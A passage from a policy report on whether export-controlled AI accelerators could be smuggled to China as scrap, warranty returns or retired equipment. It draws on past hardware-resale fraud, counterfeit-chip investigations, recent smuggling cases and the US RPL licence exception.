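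Almost 200 readers soon reported similar drives, with an average of about 25,000 hours of use, or nearly three years. heise online's *Hard disk fraud* traced the likely source to Chinese operators who had used the drives to earn the cryptocurrency Chia. When that was no longer profitable, storage in the Chia network shrank by about 15 exabytes, equal to around a million 16-terabyte drives. This figure doesn't measure how many drives were sold fraudulently. In *The Second-Hand Hard Drive Market* (2025), Seagate wrote that it suspected business customers had bought the drives new and later resold them.

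Those first sales were legal. The fraud began when someone along the chain erased the drives' usage history and sold them as new. In May 2025, Malaysian officials and Seagate's security staff raided a storage room outside Kuala Lumpur and seized almost 700 drives, according to heise online's *"End-to-end fraud" with hard drives*. Six men there reset, cleaned, relabelled and repackaged used drives, then sold them online. A Seagate sales manager had noticed their prices were too low.

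heise online's *Even more sophisticated* reports that fraudsters apparently soon learned to alter the second log, the FARM hours, as well, at first on 20-terabyte drives. Sellers would have the same reason to alter a usage log on an accelerator, so an inspector would have to know whether they could.

### Who profited, and why the owners didn't notice

| Case | Who profited | What the paperwork showed | How it came to light |
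|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and GEEP | Employees or managers who took kickbacks, and resellers (alleged) | Certificates of destruction for devices in use in China | Apple compared serial numbers with phone networks |
| Morgan Stanley | The moving company and the firms that resold the devices | Certificates of indemnification presented as certificates of destruction | A buyer found the bank's data |
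| BAN's trackers | Recyclers and exporters that avoided the cost of proper recycling | Public promises not to export, in some cases | GPS signals from abroad |
| Seagate drives | Whoever reset and relabelled the drives | New labels and an empty usage log | A buyer read a second log |

Most of the people who profited handled the equipment after its owner had stopped caring about its value. Apple had decided its phones were worth nothing to it, and Morgan Stanley's drives were a small part of closing a data centre. The owner of a retired server loses no computing power if a recycler resells it, so the owner's business is unaffected and nobody complains. The harm falls on others, such as a bank's customers or, for a controlled accelerator, the government that restricted it.

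The certificates gave the owners a reason to stop checking on their equipment. Apple did carry out an audit, but almost three years after the contract began. Morgan Stanley received documents that would have exposed the problem but filed them without reading them. In the Seagate case, the original owners had nothing to notice, because they had sold the drives and been paid.

Most of the discoveries were made because the equipment turned up somewhere it could be identified. A phone registers with a mobile network and a hard drive may still hold its owner's files, but an accelerator's memory is erased when the power goes off, and it can run in a private data centre without connecting to any public network. If the devices sent to GEEP had been A100s, Apple could not have found them by checking serial numbers against phone networks.

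## What does the history of counterfeit and recycled parts show?

Dealers have sold discarded chips as new for decades, and enough of those chips ended up in American weapons to prompt a Senate investigation. They were much cheaper and simpler than AI accelerators, but the cases show how electronic scrap gets back onto the market and who notices.

### Seven kinds of counterfeit

The US Defense Department and its contractors use the word "counterfeit" for imitations and also for genuine used parts that are cleaned up and sold as new. *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014) divides counterfeits into seven classes.

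| Class | What it is | Does it start as scrap or a reject? |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | A part taken off a used circuit board and sold as new | Yes, as scrap |
| Remarked | A part with false markings, such as a higher grade | Often, though dealers also remark new parts |
| Overproduced | Extra units that a factory makes outside its contract | No, but the factory could hide them by recording good units as rejects |
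| Out-of-specification or defective | A failed part that someone knowingly sells or steals | Yes, as a reject |
| Cloned | A copy of another company's design | No |
| Forged documentation | A part with a false certificate or revision history | Sometimes, since false papers can accompany any part |
| Tampered | A part with altered circuits, packaging or firmware | No |

Recycled and remarked parts together account for more than 80% of counterfeit incidents, according to figures cited by Guin and colleagues, so discarded equipment is probably the main source of known counterfeits.

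### How the Senate traced the parts

The Senate Armed Services Committee announced an investigation into counterfeit electronic parts in March 2011. Its staff asked large defence contractors and some of their testing companies to report every suspected counterfeit they had found over two years. The companies reported about 1,800 cases covering a million parts, according to *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2012), the record of a hearing held in November 2011.

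The staff picked about 100 of these cases and traced the parts by asking each seller where it had bought them. More than 70% led to China, and nearly all the rest led to firms in Canada and Britain known for reselling Chinese parts. Chinese officials refused to let the staff enter the mainland, so most trails ended at the name of a company in Shenzhen. The sample contains only parts that contractors had already caught, so it is a poor guide to fakes good enough to pass inspection.

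Much of the raw material was electronic waste from the United States and other countries. The committee's chairman, Carl Levin, described workers in the Chinese city of Shantou taking circuit boards apart by hand, washing the chips in river water and drying them on the pavement. Counterfeiters then sanded off the original markings, recoated the surface and printed new markings, so the chips looked new to the naked eye.

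*Counterfeit Semiconductors*, Toohey's (2011) testimony as president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, quotes a trader who had described the business to BusinessWeek. The trader's employees relabelled used commercial chips as military ones. He said the dates on the chips were "100% fake", because customers wanted parts made after 2000 and the chips came from boards from the 1980s and 1990s.

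The committee published its report, *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2012), the following May. More than 650 companies had supplied the suspect parts, according to the accompanying press release (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2012). That is fewer than three cases per supplier on average, so a blacklist of companies already caught several times would have missed many of these suppliers.

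### From scrap to a Navy helicopter

One of the committee's traces passed through an American recycler. It concerned transistors in the night-vision system of the Navy's SH-60B helicopter:

1. Huajie Electronics, in Shenzhen, sold the transistors to Pivotal Electronics, a British distributor.
2. Pivotal sold them to E-Warehouse in California.
3. E-Warehouse sold them to Thomson Broadcast, a Massachusetts company, in April 2008.
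4. Thomson sent them to Technology Conservation Group (TCG) as "e-scrap", mixed in with 72 pounds of surplus stock.
5. TCG, which both recycles electronics and sells parts, sold them as new to Texas Spectrum Electronics in July 2010.
6. Texas Spectrum built them into filters for the defence contractor Raytheon, which installed the filters in night-vision units for the Navy.

Thomson gave up the transistors as scrap in the fourth step, and they became new stock again in the fifth without anyone having to repair or relabel them. TCG said they had arrived in what looked like their original packaging. A recycler that did the same with accelerators would put units back on the market after their last owner had honestly recorded them as scrap.

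The transistors were probably counterfeit before Thomson bought them. Fairchild Semiconductor, whose name they carried, told the committee that it didn't believe it had made them. TCG later offered more transistors from the same lot to two other customers, and both refused. A laboratory working for one of them told TCG that the parts were suspect, but TCG didn't warn Texas Spectrum. Raytheon learned of the problem from the committee's staff and alerted the Navy in September 2011, 14 months after Texas Spectrum bought the parts.

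Testing failed in a different way at L-3 Communications, which made cockpit displays for military aircraft. A Shenzhen supplier, Hong Dark Electronic Trade, chose 18 memory chips and sent them to L-3's distributor for testing. All 18 passed, and Hong Dark then sold L-3 more than 10,000. L-3 discovered the fakes in November 2010, after the chip's failure rate had risen from 8.5% to 27%.

If a fifth of the lot had been fake, a random sample of 18 chips would have had a 98% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁸) of including at least one fake. That protection disappears if the seller picks the sample, or if a recycler chooses which destroyed units to show an auditor.

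### GAO's undercover purchases

The committee also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, to try buying parts online. GAO invented a company with an owner, employees and a website, and applied to join three trading platforms. Two accepted it, and none of the three contacted its references. GAO then asked for new parts in their original packaging (GAO, *DOD Supply Chain*, 2012).

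| What GAO requested | Purchases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obsolete or rare parts with real part numbers | 7 | All suspect counterfeit |
| Real part numbers with a date after production had ended | 5 | All suspect counterfeit |
| Part numbers that had never existed | 4 | Vendors supplied all four |

All 16 purchases came from vendors in China. A laboratory run by SMT Corp., a parts distributor, examined the 12 purchases with real part numbers. In one, a solvent removed the surface coating and revealed another manufacturer's name and a different part number. In another, scratches and reworked metal leads showed that the chips had already been used.

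GAO warned that the results couldn't be used to estimate how common counterfeits are. It had asked for hard-to-find parts and bought from among the cheapest offers, both of which favour counterfeiters. SMT, which sells testing services, had a commercial interest in the subject, and one of its vice presidents testified at the Senate hearing. But the four parts with invented numbers could be identified as fake without laboratory tests. Forty vendors offered to supply such parts, which no honest vendor could have had in stock.

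### What changed afterwards

Before 2012, contractors could often charge the government for replacing counterfeits they had failed to catch. Replacing suspect memory in the mission computers of one missile system cost taxpayers nearly $2.7 million. Contractors were also slow to report problems. Boeing learned in January 2010 that a supplier had found used parts, re-marked as new, in a Navy patrol aircraft. It did not tell the Navy until August 2011, after the committee had begun asking questions.

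Congress responded in the defense act for fiscal year 2012, which became law on December 31, 2011. The act made contractors responsible for detecting counterfeit electronics and generally stopped them from charging the Defense Department for the fakes or for replacing them. Contractors also have to report suspected counterfeits within 60 days to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program, a shared database. Congress has adjusted the rules every year since, according to ERAI, a private organization that collects reports of counterfeit parts.

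The database doesn't clearly show whether the law worked. Companies and agencies filed 271 reports in 2009 and 2010, or about 136 a year. From fiscal year 2011 to fiscal year 2015 they filed 526, or about 105 a year, according to GAO's *Counterfeit Parts*, an audit published in 2016. Officials told GAO that attention from Congress had increased reporting in 2011 and 2012, and that more careful purchasing partly explained the later decline. Companies could also have stopped looking for counterfeits or reporting them. In May 2026, Senator Charles Grassley (2026) was still asking the Defense Department how many contractors had missed the 60-day deadline, and whether the department bought refurbished components sold as new.

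The law did little about the supply of scrap. In 2014 an engineer at BAE Systems, an executive at SMT and a lawyer for the computer industry argued for a bill that would have kept untested and broken electronics in the United States for recycling. In their Roll Call commentary, *E-Waste Export Policy Key to Stopping Electronics Counterfeits and Protecting Military Readiness*, they called exported waste the counterfeiters' "feedstock". Congress didn't pass the bill.

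### What inspectors look for

Inspection standards have become more detailed. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes AS5553 for companies that buy parts, AS6081 for independent distributors, and AS6171 for test methods. It updated AS6171 in 2026, and inspectors discussed the changes at CALCE's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026), a meeting at the University of Maryland.

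An inspector usually starts with a low-power microscope, looking for scratches, traces of old markings and the mark a heat sink leaves on a used processor. Solvents can reveal a false coating, and X-rays can show whether the die inside has the right size and wiring. The inspector may also measure the metals in the leads or destroy a few samples by opening them to examine the die. Most of these tests compare the suspect part with one known to be genuine or with others from the same lot.

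Guin and colleagues concluded in 2014 that the standards mainly addressed recycled and remarked parts, and that none could detect every class of counterfeit. Electrical tests are particularly weak because a used chip can still work. In *2025 Annual Report*, a review of the cases sent to ERAI, Akhoundov found that 24% of suspect counterfeits had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one, so two-thirds of those with a known result had passed. He thinks the true share that pass is higher, since companies often leave successful tests out of their reports.

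### Telling a used chip from a new one

Researchers have tried to detect used chips by measuring wear. Heat and voltage gradually trap electric charge in a transistor's insulating layer (bias temperature instability). Fast-moving electrons also damage that layer as the transistor switches (hot carrier injection). Both effects make transistors switch more slowly, so signals take longer to cross a used chip.

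*Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) explains that used chips are hard to identify by their speed because new chips also vary in speed. Suppose the speeds of new chips have a standard deviation of 5%, and several years of use slow a chip by 3%. An inspector who classifies a chip as used if it is more than 1.5% slower than the average new chip will misjudge about 38% of the new chips and 38% of the used ones.

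The error rate falls to about 0.1% if the inspector knows how fast that particular chip ran when it left the factory and can measure the change to within 0.5% (one standard deviation). These percentages are illustrative, but they show why the factory's original measurement is useful.

Without that measurement, researchers look for other signs of wear. One method described by Guin and colleagues trains a classifier only on new chips, using results that manufacturers already collect in reliability tests, and flags any chip that doesn't resemble the new ones. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) uses a chip's built-in memory. Each memory cell tends to settle on the same value every time the power comes on, but ageing makes some cells less consistent.

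A wear test could expose a used A100 sold as new. It might also expose a customer who returns a worn accelerator and claims it arrived faulty. But a working accelerator stolen from a factory's reject bin has no wear, so the test would correctly show that it is new.

### Counterfeit reports in 2025

ERAI received reports of 748 suspect or substandard parts in 2025, down 29.1% from 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about 1,055. That total included one batch of 248 from the US government. Without that batch, the decline was 7.4%. ERAI's earlier reviews list 768 parts for 2022 and 786 for 2023.

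Reports fell in 2025 even though worldwide chip sales rose by about 26%. Akhoundov suggests that high-end AI components, which accounted for about 35% of that growth, are harder to counterfeit because they are complex and regulated. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rest of the growth alone would have raised sales by about 17%, yet reports still fell.

Accelerator buyers are also largely missing from the data. Independent distributors and test laboratories made about 80% of the reports in 2025, and the original chipmakers made 4%. Supermicro appeared for the first time among the brands reported to ERAI, but it sells many kinds of server parts, so this isn't evidence of counterfeit AI servers. If no fake accelerators were reported, that would be only weak evidence that none exist, and no evidence about whether genuine ones have been diverted.

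### How well the comparison fits accelerators

The financial incentive is stronger for accelerators. VisionTech, a Florida company, took in nearly $16 million between 2007 and 2009 by selling nearly 60,000 counterfeit chips, according to Toohey. That is about $270 per chip. The retired A100s offered on eBay in October 2026 were priced at about $6,200 each, 23 times as much, and a seller wouldn't need to sand or relabel them.

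Used accelerators can also pass through a chain of brokers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010), a survey of 387 companies and organizations, found that 39% had encountered counterfeits between 2005 and 2008. Incidents rose from 3,868 in 2005 to 9,356 in 2008. Many respondents couldn't trace where their parts came from, and organizations assumed someone else in the chain was testing them. The same assumption let recyclers resell equipment that their certificates listed as destroyed.

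Unlike most counterfeited parts, accelerators are recent products from a few makers. About 60% of the parts reported to ERAI in 2025 were obsolete. The armed forces often need parts for systems that are 10 or 20 years old. When the manufacturer no longer makes a part, they have to buy it from brokers. A large American cloud company can buy its accelerators from Nvidia or an established server maker, so it has little reason to risk buying from a broker. Chinese buyers of restricted accelerators are in a position more like the US Navy's, because the manufacturer can't legally sell to them.

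Software also protects accelerators better against fakes than against diversion. The driver reads the chip's model from the hardware, so a cheap processor with an H100 label would normally be exposed on installation, but a genuine H100 that a factory had falsely recorded as scrap would work with the usual drivers. Its owner would lose the manufacturer's support, though Chinese repair workshops already provide a partial substitute.

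Identifiers can help only if someone compares them with the right records. Until mid-2008, US customs officers sent chipmakers photographs of suspicious chips showing their surface codes. In almost 85% of requests, the makers could quickly tell from those codes whether the chips were fake, Toohey said. A diverted accelerator would pass this check because its codes, including any identifier in its silicon, would match Nvidia's production records. To catch it, Nvidia would also have to check whether anyone had reported the unit as scrapped.

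Overproduction is the nearest match among the seven classes, since overproduced chips come from the real production line and differ from legitimate ones only in the paperwork. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) describes how to identify a memory chip's manufacturer and model from its behaviour, but the method can't detect overproduced chips because they behave exactly like authorized ones. No physical test could distinguish a stolen, unused H100 from one that Nvidia sold normally.

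Counting parts can reveal problems that tests miss. The connector maker Omnetics found that distributors in China were offering more of its products than it had ever made, according to Akhoundov. Several brokers may advertise the same stock, so the offers don't show how many extra connectors existed, but they gave Omnetics a reason to investigate. A regulator could similarly reconcile the number of accelerators offered for sale with the number made.

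Buyers deceived by counterfeits also complain. L-3 found its counterfeit memory because displays were failing, and buyers who pay for new parts have a reason to test them. Someone in China who knowingly buys a diverted H100 gets what they paid for and has no reason to tell anyone.

The Senate committee's tracing method is harder to use on smuggled AI chips. Its staff started with parts held by American contractors, who cooperated, and traced them back to sellers in Shenzhen. A smuggled accelerator may be in a Chinese data centre that US investigators can't enter, so they would usually have to start with the factories, repair centres and recyclers that declared units scrapped.

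## Have AI chips been diverted as scrap or returns?

In the best-documented AI chip smuggling cases, smugglers bought accelerators, usually new, through a company that hid the real customer. None includes proof that anyone passed off a working accelerator as a factory reject, a warranty return or a retired unit. However, these cases come from export-control indictments and investigative journalism. A worker who sold rejected chips out of a plant in Taiwan or South Korea would probably be charged with theft or breach of trust, and people who track smuggling might never hear of it.

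### Two ways of estimating the smuggled total

Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips once from the supply side and once from the black market in China.

The supply-side estimate starts with 12 cases from 2024 and 2025, covering about 157,000 chips. Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which gives about 282,000 because many of the chips are newer than the H100. It then lowers the figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

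The black-market estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for chips that reach users without a broker. This gives about 700,000. Combining this with the other estimate produces a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 466,000 physical chips.

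The 170,000 difference between the two medians is poor evidence of a hidden channel such as scrap, because the supply-side range runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million and the black-market range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI attributes the higher black-market figure to multiplying two very uncertain numbers. A chip stolen as scrap and sold in Shenzhen would be part of the black-market total and missing from the list of known diversions, but the supply-side estimate already includes an allowance for undetected smuggling by any route.

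### Where the chips were supposed to be

The largest criminal case began in March 2026, when US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw. They allege that the group sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company in Southeast Asia, which sent most of them on to China. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes that the company isn't a defendant.

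The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with non-working replicas so that compliance staff would think the servers were still there. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, two participants removed labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and put them on the replicas, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that there were thousands of replicas and that surveillance cameras had filmed the relabelling.

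The replicas made the servers appear to be still in stock. Epoch AI puts the case at about 80,000 accelerators, which would fill 10,000 eight-accelerator servers, and no customer could credibly claim that so many new servers had failed. But putting the servers' labels on replicas could also defeat a check on scrap. A recycler that scanned the labels and shredded the replicas could certify in good faith that it had destroyed servers that were in fact running in China.

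Smugglers have tampered with serial numbers in other ways. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* describes customers who copied the serial numbers of Supermicro servers onto other machines and smugglers who changed the serial number in a server's operating system.

Reporters have also used serial numbers to trace diverted machines. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Gigabyte system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators was in a Shanghai data centre. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) identifies it as a GB300 NVL72 rack. According to a second-hand account, Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026), a Chinese company had pledged the rack as collateral for a $14 million loan, and Bloomberg looked up the rack's serial number in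 a public warranty database.

Gigabyte then traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The company said the equipment should not have ended up in Shanghai and that it didn't know how this had happened. The customer could have claimed that the rack was scrap, though that would have been strange for a machine at most about a year old. Gigabyte would presumably have known if the rack had been returned under warranty.

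A similar check linked 22 Dell servers in Shanghai to Aperia, a cloud company in Singapore that denies wrongdoing. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says a person familiar with Dell's sale confirmed the serial numbers. Dell said it stopped all sales and support to Aperia in February 2025 because of concerns about diversion.

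In the Hao Global case, the smugglers bought a part that a repair department might also order. The Wire China reports that the company paid Lenovo $10.8 million in October 2024 for 60 H100 baseboards, the circuit boards that connect up to eight accelerators. If all the boards were full, the order contained 480 accelerators at $22,500 each. The buyer lied about the customer, however, telling Lenovo that the boards were for a user in the United States when the real customer was in Shenzhen.

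The table shows where the accelerators in six of the cases were supposed to be. The quantities come from Epoch AI, except for the Gigabyte rack. Most of the cases are allegations that no court has tested, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

| Case | Alleged quantity | Where the accelerators were supposed to be |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | About 80,000 | In a Southeast Asian customer's warehouses |
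| Megaspeed | Up to 50,000 | At Megaspeed's own sites |
| Aperia | About 10,000 | With Aperia in Singapore |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | With a user in the United States |
| Florida property company | 400 | With the company, which prosecutors call a front |
| Gigabyte rack | 72 | With a customer in Malaysia |

In each case, the records had the accelerators in use or in storage somewhere legitimate. Nobody seems to have needed to declare them broken.

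### Shipments to Vietnam for testing

C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that traces illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, in trade data from 2023 to 2025. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China, and some had first travelled from Taiwan to Vietnam. Vietnam has chip-testing plants, which provide a plausible reason for sending chips there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

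Testing is a useful excuse for moving chips because they normally pass between companies for it, and some fail. If someone in Vietnam recorded a working chip as a failure, they could send it to Hong Kong and the sender's accounts would still balance. The published findings don't show that anyone did this, as they include no test results or scrap records for the chips. The shippers may have cited testing only to get the chips past customs. An auditor could settle the question by asking the testing plant for its work order and each chip's result.

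Some of the shipments' customs entries also listed no weight, freight or insurance, and declared suspiciously round values. One Hong Kong importer, Profit New Limited, accounted for $8.7 million in a single day in March 2025, or 65% of the total value. The United States tightened its controls shortly afterwards, and the approaching deadline may explain the rush better than any testing schedule.

All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group of open-source investigators, found that a Vietnamese company had shipped 24 A100s to the other main importer, ELB International, in two consignments in July and October 2024. This is further evidence that the route exists, although both groups relied on trade data and may have seen some of the same entries.

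The quantities are small. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, $13.4 million would buy about 440 chips. C4ADS counts only chips the documents mention by name, so the true flow is probably larger.

### Surplus stock and dismantled servers

Two press reports describe chips that may have gone uncounted as surplus or retired equipment. In January 2024, Reuters found that Chinese universities and military bodies had bought banned Nvidia chips in small batches. Some Chinese dealers said they bought unused stock from large American companies, according to 444's *A kínai hadsereg az amerikai tiltás ellenére is hozzájut a fejlett nyugati* (2024), a Hungarian summary. The summary doesn't name the companies or say how many chips they sold, and dealers have a reason to claim a respectable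 source. If the claim is true, the chips were new surplus stock rather than scrap, and the first sale may have been lawful.

In the second report, from December 2025, The Information said the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had developed a model using thousands of chips that had been dismantled abroad and brought into China, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. DeepSeek didn't respond to a request for comment. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and called the idea "far-fetched".

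If the report is right, the owners of the dismantled servers could have recorded them as retired, which would have removed the accelerators from the count. They could also have kept the empty cases on the books as working equipment, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did with their replicas.

The memory allegedly taken from packages in the CoAsia and Faraday case had passed its tests, and it wasn't part of an accelerator when it left Taiwan. Broken accelerators have value because workshops in Shenzhen repair them, but the ones those workshops repair are already in China.

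### What Nvidia says, and what its critics say

In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that AI servers were too large and heavy to smuggle. By October 2026, a spokesperson was saying that authorities and the press had identified "insignificant diversion", according to Mint's *Nvidia share price slips 3%*. On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He denied that Nvidia had broken any export rules.

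Whether diversion is insignificant depends partly on what one counts. The spokesperson referred to diversion that others had identified, which is much less than the probable total. Epoch AI's median estimate equals only about 3% of the world's stock of AI computing power (the bottom of its range is about 1.3%), but about a third of China's.

Critics also argue that Nvidia didn't look very hard. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on export compliance. It also says more than $800 million worth of technology containing Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed in the eight months after Nvidia supposedly blocked the company.

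The front company in the Supermicro case was OBON, in Bangkok, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. US officials said Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the data-centre space for everything it bought. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity, not a warning sign.

The Megaspeed dispute matters most for chips that leave as scrap or returns, because it concerns whether Nvidia can count a customer's GPUs. Huang had said that Nvidia "studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". The company later acknowledged that it had identified "substantially" all of them. According to a House committee, Huang indicated in a closed session that he didn't know how many accelerators Megaspeed had bought.

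Huang told the Senate that the smuggling happens further down the chain, among "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). If so, Nvidia is unlikely to know when one of those owners scraps an accelerator. Nvidia needed outside questions to check 136,000 processors at one customer, so it would probably miss a few hundred false scrap records spread across many.

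### Rare, or just hard to see?

The simplest explanation for the lack of cases is that smugglers haven't needed to use scrap or returns. A front company can order hundreds of new servers at once, with matching parts, and it doesn't need an accomplice in a factory or repair centre. False returns and rejects produce only a few accelerators at a time.

The other explanation is that the channel exists but nobody is looking for it. Investigators found the known cases through unusually large orders, shipping records, messages between suspects, and serial numbers in Chinese loan papers. A customer who reports an accelerator as broken and keeps it doesn't have to place a suspicious order. Even when investigators find a serial number in China, they normally trace who bought the machine, which won't show that the buyer later reported it as scrap.

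The 12 cases in Epoch AI's list can be used for a rough test. Epoch AI doesn't describe any of them as involving scrap, returns or retirement. Suppose that a fifth of all diversion schemes used exits and that investigators were equally likely to find them. The chance that none of the 12 would be an exit case is then

$$0.8^{12} \approx 7\%$$

If exit schemes were five times harder to find, they would make up only about 5% of detected cases, and the chance of seeing none would be about 56%. The record is therefore fairly good evidence against a common, easily detected channel, but it can't rule out one that investigators rarely notice.

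The size of the smuggling trade favours the first explanation. Too few chips leave as scrap or returns to have supplied most of 466,000 chips, so purchases through front companies must account for most of the total. But false scrap and returns could still have supplied hundreds or a few thousand accelerators without noticeably changing any of the estimates.

A direct test would be to check the serial numbers of accelerators found in China against the makers' return and scrap records. Gigabyte has already done the equivalent for sales, but no company or government seems to have published such a comparison for returns or scrap.

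### Would stricter checks on sales push smugglers towards scrap?

The displacement argument is that if governments and sellers make front companies harder to use, smugglers will turn to less scrutinised sources, such as scrap and returns. Checks on sales became much stricter in late 2026. In mid-November, the US government began requiring overseas data centres that serve customers in certain countries to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The government then blacklisted Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and told smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can show roughly where its chips are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

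By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is about $112,500 per accelerator, including its share of the server, or five times the $22,500 that Hao Global paid for each H100 in 2024. The server price came from a single Reuters source, so it is only a rough guide. At prices like these, an invoice at list price does little to deter a customer from keeping a supposedly failed accelerator.

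But smugglers who fail with one front company can try another. Gerut describes a group of three men that allegedly used false buyers in Thailand to order 750 servers for $170 million. The seller's compliance checks stopped the purchase, and the group then tried to order another 500 servers, which also failed. There is no sign that the men considered scrap or returns, though this is only one case, and it predates the latest restrictions.

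Scrap and returns also couldn't replace the volume of chips being smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips. Its figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, which is more than the number of physical accelerators. In the high case for returns, diverting 5% of them would yield 3,750 accelerators a year per million in use. For a stock of 22 million, that is about 82,500 a year, less than a third of the 280,000. It would also require false claims on a huge scale in almost every country that has AI data centres.

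Quality is also a problem. A module that really failed needs repair, and a retired one is several years old. False returns provide working modules, but one at a time, while the most valuable Blackwell systems are racks of 72 accelerators that work together. A large AI company would have trouble building a reliable cluster from modules obtained in these ways.

The universities and institutes that C4ADS identified bought only 56 chips in about six months, and a single dishonest repair centre might be able to supply that many. If diversion shifts to scrap and returns, it will probably start with small buyers like these.

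Large buyers have had an easier alternative, which is to rent accelerators abroad. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance". The Korea Times reports that Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor. The November rules make renting harder, which strengthens the displacement argument.

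A change in China's import policy could again weaken the incentive for false returns. About 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong while Beijing withholds approval for large-scale imports, according to CNA. If Beijing let them in, they would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 combined, and the price that makes a false return worthwhile would probably fall.

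## What does the law require when a chip is replaced, returned or scrapped?

An American company that ships a replacement accelerator abroad must often ensure that the old one is returned or destroyed. This requirement comes from License Exception RPL, which covers servicing and replacement. A license exception lets an exporter ship controlled goods without applying for a license if it meets certain conditions.

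### One part out, one part back

eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, from the US government's online edition of its regulations, gives the text as it stood in August 2026. RPL lets an exporter replace parts "one-for-one" in equipment that has already gone abroad. Parts include subassemblies, such as a circuit board with components mounted on it, so an accelerator module should qualify. Four conditions matter for a chip count:

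- The original equipment must have left the United States, or moved between foreign countries, lawfully. Nobody can use RPL to repair a smuggled server.
- The replacement can't improve the equipment, so a seller can't answer a failed H100 with an H200.
- The exporter can't build up a stock of spares abroad, although it can refill a stock that it had permission to send with the original equipment.
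- The old part must either go back promptly to the supplier, or to a foreign firm the supplier controls, or end in destruction abroad.

Similar rules apply when the seller replaces a complete defective unit, such as a server. A unit that has simply worn out from normal use doesn't qualify. For most countries, the replacement must also be free apart from transport and labour, and the old unit must be returned or destroyed before the new one ships or "promptly after". That wording lets the seller ship the replacement first, but it doesn't set a number of days for dealing with the old unit.

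RPL can conflict with the warranty contracts described earlier. A customer who keeps the old module and pays for the replacement has two modules, but RPL allows only one. If exports to the destination require a licence, the seller would presumably need one for the extra module. Services that let customers keep a failed GPU can also conflict with RPL, which would still require the customer to destroy it.

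RPL matters more for AI chips than for most goods because it is one of the few licence exceptions still available for them. According to BIS's *License Exceptions* (December 2025 version), section 740.2(a)(9) blocks most exceptions for controlled AI chips going to China and many other countries of concern, or to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese customer that lawfully bought a controlled accelerator can therefore receive a replacement under RPL without a new licence, unless the original licence forbids it.

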